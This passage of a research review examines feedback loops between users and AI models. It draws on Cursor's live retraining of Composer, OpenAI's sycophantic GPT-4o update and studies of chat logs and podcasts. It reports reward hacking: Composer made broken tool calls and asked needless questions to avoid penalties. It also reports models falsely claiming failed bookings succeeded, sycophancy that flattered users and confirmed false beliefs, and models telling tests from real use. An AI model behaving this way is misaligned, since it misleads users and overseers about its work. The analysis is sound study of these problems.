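Across all studies, the evidence that feedback made a difference is weak. Neither figure in the first row is clearly different from zero, and the 95 percent interval for the gap between them runs from −0.01 to 0.69. The evidence is stronger for studies in which the AI explained its answers. Without feedback, explanations were associated with worse results, perhaps because people couldn't tell good explanations from merely convincing ones. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

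None of the 74 studies assigned outcome feedback at random, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways, such as the type of task. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other characteristics of the studies, and the direction of the results stayed the same. The favourable figure for feedback with explanations comes from only 24 of the 370 measured effects. In three studies with data for each case, participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

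The face task would be a good way to test this. An experimenter could repeat the third stage and show half of the participants the correct answer after each array. The network misclassified about half of the happy arrays and a fifth of the sad ones. In 30 arrays, the usual length of such studies, a participant would see it misclassify about seven happy arrays and three sad ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 300 arrays, the numbers would be about 74 and 29, and the bias would be much easier to notice. If participants with feedback still drifted towards "more sad", knowing the right answers would offer less protection than the re-analysis suggests.

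Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback of this kind works best when it is accurate and prompt. People rarely get such feedback on personal advice. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to a friend, that person doesn't see how the friend would have responded.

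## Company reports of models updated from user feedback

When a company retrains a product on its users' reactions, the same people then use the new version. This closes the feedback loop, which Glickman and Sharot's experiments did not do. Company reports also cover far more people than any experiment, but companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the figures.

### Two earlier chatbots

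Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022 and asked users to rate its messages and explain what was wrong with the bad ones. Some users tried to provoke toxic replies, so the team needed ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. In 2023, Meta released BlenderBot 3x, a version trained on this feedback.

Chai Research, which runs an app for talking to AI characters, trained for engagement instead. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues described a reward model trained on users' behaviour to predict which replies would keep them talking. The app generated several candidate replies and showed one that scored highly, without changing the chatbot's weights. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 percent. These figures measure how much people used the app, so they don't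 show whether users benefited.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. One of its models, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit. Another, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company began in 2026 to train Composer on live use, as it already did with Tab:

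1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users who leave the choice of model to the editor, a setting called Auto.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything.
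5. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. This matters because the rewards are noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress even with fresh data. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

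They turned to real users because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating a computer. Kongsilp's simulated polite shoppers illustrate the difficulty, since their reactions followed probabilities set by hand.

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Cursor reports these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
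|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error. They also don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If they are relative and 10 percent of conversations originally contained a complaint, the new rate would be about 9.7 percent. A test would need roughly 140,000 conversations per version to detect a difference that small reliably. A company of Cursor's size could plausibly collect that many, so the improvement may well be real, but readers can't verify it without the missing details.

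The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, since part of the reward comes from the edits, so they show that training had its intended effect on the behavior it targeted. They are weaker evidence that the code got better, because a programmer who trusts the agent enough to stop reading its code will also keep more edits and complain less. The shorter wait is the easiest of the three to interpret because it does not depend on anyone's judgement.

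*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) cites Cursor's finding that a newly trained Tab model showed 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to read and reject.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer uses tools, for instance to open a file, and a tool call in the wrong format is invalid and fails. Cursor originally discarded all examples with invalid calls from the training data, so these examples could never bring a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

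Suppose a successful attempt scores +1, a failed one −1, and a broken call 0 because it is discarded. If the model has a 20 percent chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a broken call is the better choice. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

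In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Programmers want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function kept favouring questions over risky edits, and the share of responses that contained an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the first problem or exactly what they changed to fix the second.

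In both the assistance game and CollabLLM, asking a question lowers the reward. Cursor's reward had no such deduction, so the model could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to get something done will object, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

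The last point is true, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking happens when it doesn't. Cursor's own two cases don't support the rest of the argument very well either. In the first, a user whose task failed after a broken tool call may have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected training. In the second, Cursor noticed a falling edit rate on its own charts. Neither account mentions a user complaint.

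People can also catch a model cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on simulated coding sessions. Staff noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, so they added rewards to discourage such habits.

Training on real user sessions prevents a model from earning reward by exploiting flaws in a simulator. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks in the simulation that earn extra reward. A model trained on real sessions can still gain reward from anything users fail to notice. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programming students approved faulty programs more often after the model was trained, and the models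 that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

Cursor's argument therefore seems right for faults that users notice quickly and that the reward then penalizes. For other faults, the company depends on its tests and staff. One test used on each new version, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers, so its standard comes from them rather than from the users whose approval trains the model. Like real requests, the tasks are described vaguely, in a median of 390 characters, and require large changes, with a median of 181 lines. Separate tests check how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. When discussing the successor model, Composer 2.5, in May 2026, Cursor acknowledged that existing benchmarks capture communication style and the right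 amount of effort poorly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users often ask for things that are harder to check than code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o, then the default model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had made only five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024 and reviewed each one in several ways, so the problem was not a product of rapid retraining.

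OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The weight given to each signal can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.74 to 0.64. If they count for 50 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the ratings count for more than 40 percent.

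OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company has not published a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would directly measure that signal's contribution.

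Other accounts blame user feedback more directly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, teams at the company concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes an older practice of training GPT-4o on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because the model was popular.

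### Why the review did not stop it

Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The company then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

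Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the favourable A/B results. The company released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

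The events that followed took less than a week:

- On Thursday, 24 April, OpenAI began the release, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.
- On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it before paying users did, as Fortune reported.

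Cheng and colleagues later found that people rate sycophantic advice more highly, so the A/B test could favor a sycophantic model even while correctly measuring what users liked. OpenAI noticed the problem through other channels, including public mockery. When one user asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, which Altman had also criticized when he complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. A company that bundles many changes into one release cannot easily withdraw only the harmful one.

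### What companies have changed

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase that users could join to give direct feedback, and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction could expose flattery that people enjoy at first and tire of later, but it would not protect someone like Bob, whose standards the AI had changed.

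OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a more direct remedy. The company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The A/B results are more convincing, because a model can learn the peculiarities of a fixed test. But if the same kind of automatic judge was used for both the reward and the measurement, both would miss any sycophancy it overlooks.

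OpenAI continued to use user feedback with GPT-5, which included a router, a component that selects which model answers a request. The company trained the router continuously on signals such as which answers users preferred and when they switched models. Training a router this way is less likely to produce flattering answers than training the model that writes them, though the router could still learn to select whichever model people find more agreeable.

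OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. By late November, OpenAI was letting customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is reasonable for many tasks, but people had also returned more often to HH.

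OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an update of 6 August 2026, describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. The complaints determine which questions to check, and a judge with web access decides whether the new answers are correct, so pleasing the person who complained does not improve the model's score. The new GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors on this test than the model it replaced.

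OpenAI also had to decide how to weigh conflicting test results for the same update. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, a test that OpenAI had deliberately made hard, 90.1 percent of the model's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7 percent for the June version and 85.2 percent for the May version. The rate of violations had therefore tripled since June. OpenAI saw no such increase in online experiments and released the model, promising to monitor it and investigate the discrepancy.

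Unlike in April 2025, the online experiments measured harmful replies as well as user satisfaction. Still, the company had promised to let imperfect measures block a release, and it gave no sample size for the online result. Serious conversations about self-harm are rare, so a small experiment could easily miss a change.

Other companies use feedback to guide developers without converting each reaction into a reward. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, found that its agent lacked efficient tools for tracing where a piece of code is defined and used. Its engineers built the tools, added them to the product and the training environment, and trained the model again. This process takes longer than Cursor's cycle, but it requires someone to understand the problem before the model changes.

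### What users could check, and when

The cases differ more in what the feedback could reveal than in how much of it the companies had:

| | Composer 1.5 | GPT-4o, April 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Edits kept, dissatisfied follow-ups | Thumbs, comparisons, return visits | Flagged factual errors, used as a test |
| What users could verify | Whether the code works, if they run it | Tone and some facts, but seldom the quality of personal advice | Whether a fact is wrong, if they know or look it up |
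| How soon | Often within an hour | At once for tone, after weeks or never for advice | Anywhere from at once to never |
| Evidence behind the release | Tests for regressions, including CursorBench | Fixed tests and A/B results, despite testers' doubts | Fixed and simulated tests, with online experiments |

Composer's users have the best chance of catching a mistake before their reaction becomes training data, though a security flaw may stay hidden for months. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge the finished result instead of each edit. Feedback would then be more like the hindsight feedback Liang and colleagues tested, but there would be fewer chances to notice a mistake early.

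### The argument for learning continuously

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning, namely those that are too limited to behave optimally everywhere but still receive a reward signal in use. Freezing such a system makes sense only if the best behaviour is within reach, as with a checkers program that has solved the game. Elsewhere, a frozen model gets worse until somebody retrains it, because its own actions and outside events alter its surroundings, the goals change, and situations arise that its training didn't cover.

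In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began to use a matching system that learns during use from the results of assigning drivers to riders. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, annual revenue rose by more than $30 million, and pickup times improved. Lyft first tested the system by alternating between the old and new methods and comparing the results.

Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that a fixed model is safer because developers can test it thoroughly. They reply that the tests reflect past conditions, so a fixed model either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that can take over. They accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, but object that people, rather than the system, usually decide when and how to update.

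Cursor's experience complicates that last point. Both of its reward hacks scored well on the measure used at the time, so a system that chose its own updates would have had no reason to undo them. People corrected them by changing the reward.

The argument also applies only where the reward signal can be trusted, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. A matching system cannot produce a completed ride by flattering the rider. But they also count click-through rates among the reliable signals that companies neglect, and a click may reflect curiosity, habit or a misleading headline. They treat a recommender's ability to change its users' preferences as another reason to keep adapting, while in the models of Carroll and colleagues it is a reason for caution.

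### The case for slower, reviewed updates

Some effects of a model update take longer to appear than the time between updates in a fast cycle. OpenAI took two days after full release to recognise an obvious change in tone. A five-hour cycle would have produced about nine more versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. On the same cycle, Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of sycophantic advice would have spanned about 100 versions. It would have been impossible to tell which version caused any effect, and the results would have described models no longer in use.

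Releasing updates slowly does not by itself prevent bad ones. The GPT-4o update came after months of work and several reviews, and people who had noticed something wrong could not stop it. Large, infrequent releases also make the cause of a fault harder to find, because many changes arrive together. A company that releases small changes every few hours can more easily identify and withdraw a bad one, as long as the fault shows up quickly.

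Developers could therefore decide how quickly to update a model based on how soon the effects become visible. They might update a coding model within hours, based on whether its code passes tests that the model cannot alter. They could test changes to how a chatbot gives personal advice for several weeks before adopting them, keeping some users on the old version throughout. Lyft's method of alternating between versions would not work for such a trial, because users would carry any changes in their habits or beliefs from one version to the other.

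## Observation of everyday use

Companies can run A/B tests on their users, but outside researchers mostly work from records of ordinary use, such as chat logs or recorded speech. These records cover people over months or years. Because nobody assigned those people to use AI or avoid it, changes in the records may have causes other than AI.

### Measuring how varied users' messages are

Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem gives conditions for lock-in, also looked for early signs of it in WildChat, analysing 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over 12 months. They reasoned that if users and models keep learning from each other, users' messages should become less varied, especially after new model versions are released.

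A language model first extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change". Software then arranged them in a tree $\mathcal{T}$, with specific concepts at the bottom and broader clusters above. Another model picked out the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and the main analysis used only these. Its measure, lineage diversity, is equivalent to

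$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{T}| \,/\, |\mathcal{T}_{u,v}|\,\big]}{\log |\mathcal{T}|}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two concepts drawn at random from users' messages, $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of concepts in the tree, and $|\mathcal{T}_{u,v}|$ is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If every pair shares a cluster of 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 and $D$ is 0.5. If all pairs are unrelated, $D$ is 1, and if everyone mentions the same concept, it is 0.

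A few very close pairs can dominate this average. If 0.1 percent of pairs were the same concept twice and the rest were unrelated, $D$ would be about 0.5. At 1 percent, it would be about 0.33. A small group of people who repeatedly send the same request could therefore lower the overall score. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by removing 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others. Most of the removed conversations came from automated use.

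The measure also records which subjects people raise, not their views on them. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may mention identical concepts. Finding that diversity fell is therefore much weaker than finding that people agree on a belief, let alone a false one.

### Before and after a new version

WildChat's operators switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during the year, and three of these switches had enough data for a test. Qiu and colleagues fitted one curve to the diversity scores before each switch and another to those after it, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly on that date. Most other influences change gradually, so they should not cause an abrupt change in slope.

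On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches. The result for the second GPT-3.5 update depended on the measure, and one alternative measure showed a slight upward turn. Qiu and colleagues report the direction and significance of these changes but don't give their size as percentages.

A separate analysis gives a better idea of the size. It followed the most active 1 percent of users and estimated how much each version update changed the diversity of a given person's messages, with time, language and other factors held constant. The table converts the estimates into standard deviations of the variation that the analysis left unexplained:

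| Measure of diversity | Change per version update | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Spread across topics, value-laden concepts | −0.14 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden concepts | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| Depth-based diversity, value-laden concepts | about 0 | 0.98 |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts, without automated use | −0.04 | 0.35 |

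All six estimates are small and negative, but only two are statistically significant. They come from overlapping data, so they are not six separate confirmations.

Over the whole year, value-laden concepts became more varied in conversations with GPT-3.5 but less varied in those with GPT-4. Among light users, those who had more conversations raised more varied subjects, while among heavy users they raised less varied ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that newcomers discover new uses over time, and that people who find the model unhelpful leave early.

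### Other reasons for the decline

The user population may have changed. Comparing users with themselves addresses this, but that analysis covers only 181 to 272 heavy users, depending on the measure. For everyone else, the curve could bend because different people arrived after the switch. People may also have moved some tasks from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden subjects.

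New abilities are a harder problem because they arrive with the new version. If an update handles long documents better, people may bring it more editing work. If it refuses more political questions, they may stop asking them. Either change would shift the trend at the time of release, even if the new version had learned nothing from its users. Qiu and colleagues argue that the decline lasts too long to come from people briefly trying something new, but a permanent feature could change how people use the system for as long as it remains.

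Topics also change with the news and the academic year. With only three switches, one coincidence could strongly affect the result. Researchers could check for this by running the same test on dates without an update and seeing how often the curve still bends.

Users' messages changed after the models did. However, Qiu and colleagues assume that each version had learned from recent users, and they do not trace the effect of the narrower messages on the next version. They call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

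### Conversations that could lead users astray

Individual conversations can give more direct signs of influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

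A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could disempower the user. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls both the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient may still be very well served.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The last column of the table counts conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted against their values:

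| Type | What could happen | Severe potential | Signs that it did happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, mild cases of each type occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development. Software development accounted for about 40 percent of use.

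These rates are approximate. More than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The last column probably misses many cases, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to report it.

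In some of the conversations with signs of action distortion, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". In others, users came to believe in conspiracies against them and ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most of these users still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

Conversations with potential for reality distortion usually escalated. A user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user built a larger claim on the confirmation, much as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. This comes close to mutual adaptation within a single conversation, because both sides change what they say. But some of these users might have developed the same beliefs without Claude. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see what users believed before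 or after it.

### Why the rate appeared to rise

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues measured change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

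A shift towards personal topics explains at most part of the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rise continued gradually over several months, which suggests the new models were not the only cause. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. Suppose that of every 100 ratings, 50 are complaints about simple errors and 2 are for conversations with disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the errors, only 75 ratings remain, and the same 2 conversations make up 2.7 percent of them instead of 2 percent. The rate rises by a third even though those conversations have not changed. Sharma and colleagues list this among several explanations that they cannot tell apart.

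### When a good rating goes with a bad outcome

Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to lead them to false beliefs, to judgements that were not their own, or to actions against their values. This held for each of the three types. The share was below average when there were signs that users had adopted such judgements or acted against their values, but it remained above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

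Part of the difference may come from timing. A user who receives a polished message for an estranged relative can judge the wording at once, but not how the relative will take it. Users can correct their initial rating after seeing the outcome, as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment did, but someone who has become convinced of a conspiracy may remain grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it.

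However, the low ratings after harmful actions partly result from the method. The classifier often identified such cases by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. It would have missed users who were pleased with the outcome or never reported it. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

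Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would prefer disempowering answers, as users appeared to. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering answers. This reward model would therefore not amplify the problem, as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might, but it would not correct it either.

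### Words that pass from models to people

Vocabulary is easier to trace than beliefs because early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused certain words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward looked for the cause of this overuse and considered RLHF a plausible one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a follow-up study that ties the overuse to human feedback more directly, using a Llama model. Juzek and Ward's paper is about the model's word choice, although press coverage has credited them with showing that people now talk like ChatGPT.

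Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of speech from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. They chose unscripted shows so that speakers were unlikely to be reading text written by AI. The use of twenty words associated with AI rose by about 23 percent overall, while the use of their synonyms showed no significant change. "Surpass" more than doubled, from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but "crucial" and "realm" became less common. The mix of podcasts also changed, with *Lex Fridman* growing from about 21 to 31 percent of the words. Anderson and colleagues do not settle what caused the rise.

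*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. Its latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, screened for spontaneous conversation. The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. They combined other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed the same pattern before its release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent higher than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95 percent interval 22 to 63).

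Other words that ChatGPT favoured also tended to become more common. Of the 36 it favoured most, 28 rose in use and 8 fell, though only 15 of these changes were statistically credible. The team repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date and found no comparable rise.

They also ran a randomised experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent. Only 3 percent had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's word choice for at least a few minutes, and the podcasts suggest that something similar happened on a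 larger scale.

The trend for "delve" later reversed. In the last six months of the data, its use was 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in a general sample. Public discussion had made the word a sign of AI writing, and later GPT models used it much less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it and that OpenAI changed its models in response.

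Both people and models changed, but the study shows only that models influenced people. It does not show that the models dropped "delve" because speakers had, since OpenAI may have responded to the same public jokes as everyone else. If human feedback caused the original overuse, then people also influenced models, but the people who rated the answers were not necessarily those who later picked up the words.

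### One learner over seven weeks

Podcasts show what people say but not which AI answers they have read. *Co-Adaptation in an Ecosystem of Human–Machine Dyadic Interaction*, by Beccia and Massaro, introduces a group of studies that include both the user's messages and the AI's answers. The studies follow one graduate student in a scientific writing course at a Korean university, who revised a paper with ChatGPT-3.5 once a week for seven weeks. Each conversation had 11 to 25 turns, and ChatGPT had hidden instructions to act as an English writing teacher.

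Three teams analysed the same conversations. Beccia, Park and Williams, in *Co-Adaptation in Learner–ChatGPT Dyadic Interaction*, traced the words, grammatical forms and topics that the learner and ChatGPT both used. Chen and Ostolaza combined word counts with a close reading of each turn. Repeated interaction doesn't always make partners more alike. Massaro and Wicker found that the learner's and ChatGPT's conversational styles grew further apart, possibly because of ChatGPT's unnatural replies.

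Turn-by-turn records, unlike monthly averages, can show who used an expression first and whether the other side took it up. But this learner also attended weekly lectures and summarised them for ChatGPT, so a new phrase might have come from the course. With one learner and no comparison, the records can suggest that each side responded to the other, but not establish that ChatGPT caused a lasting change in the learner.

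### Data that would separate the explanations

Staggered releases would provide the missing comparison. Suppose a company gives a new version to a random half of its users in March and to the other half in June. By the end of May, the diversity of messages has fallen from 0.60 in both groups to 0.54 in the first and 0.57 in the second. News, seasons and growing experience affect both groups, so they account for the fall of 0.03 in the second group, and the new version accounts for the additional 0.03 in the first. The company would have to follow the same people throughout, including those who stop using the product, because otherwise the effect of people leaving could be mistaken for a change in the people who stayed.

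This would show that the new version changed users, but not that it did so because of what it had learned from them. To test that, the company could train two new versions that differ only in their data, one on recent conversations and the other on conversations from before the previous release. If messages narrow more among users of the version trained on recent conversations, those conversations caused the difference. The company could then train each version's successor on messages from that version's users to see whether the gap keeps growing.

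Chat logs would not be enough to measure the results, because people choose what to discuss. Researchers could also ask everyone the same questions about their beliefs at fixed intervals, and ask a month later about advice they had followed. Influence may also spread between the groups, since a person who has never used the new version can pick up words it often uses from a colleague who has. Assigning whole workplaces or regions to one version would reduce this problem, but detecting an effect of the same size would require many more users.

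AI companies are best placed to run such trials, but Qiu and colleagues point out that outsiders could run part of one with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. Outsiders could then test how the answers change people, but they would need control over the training to test how people's feedback changes the model.
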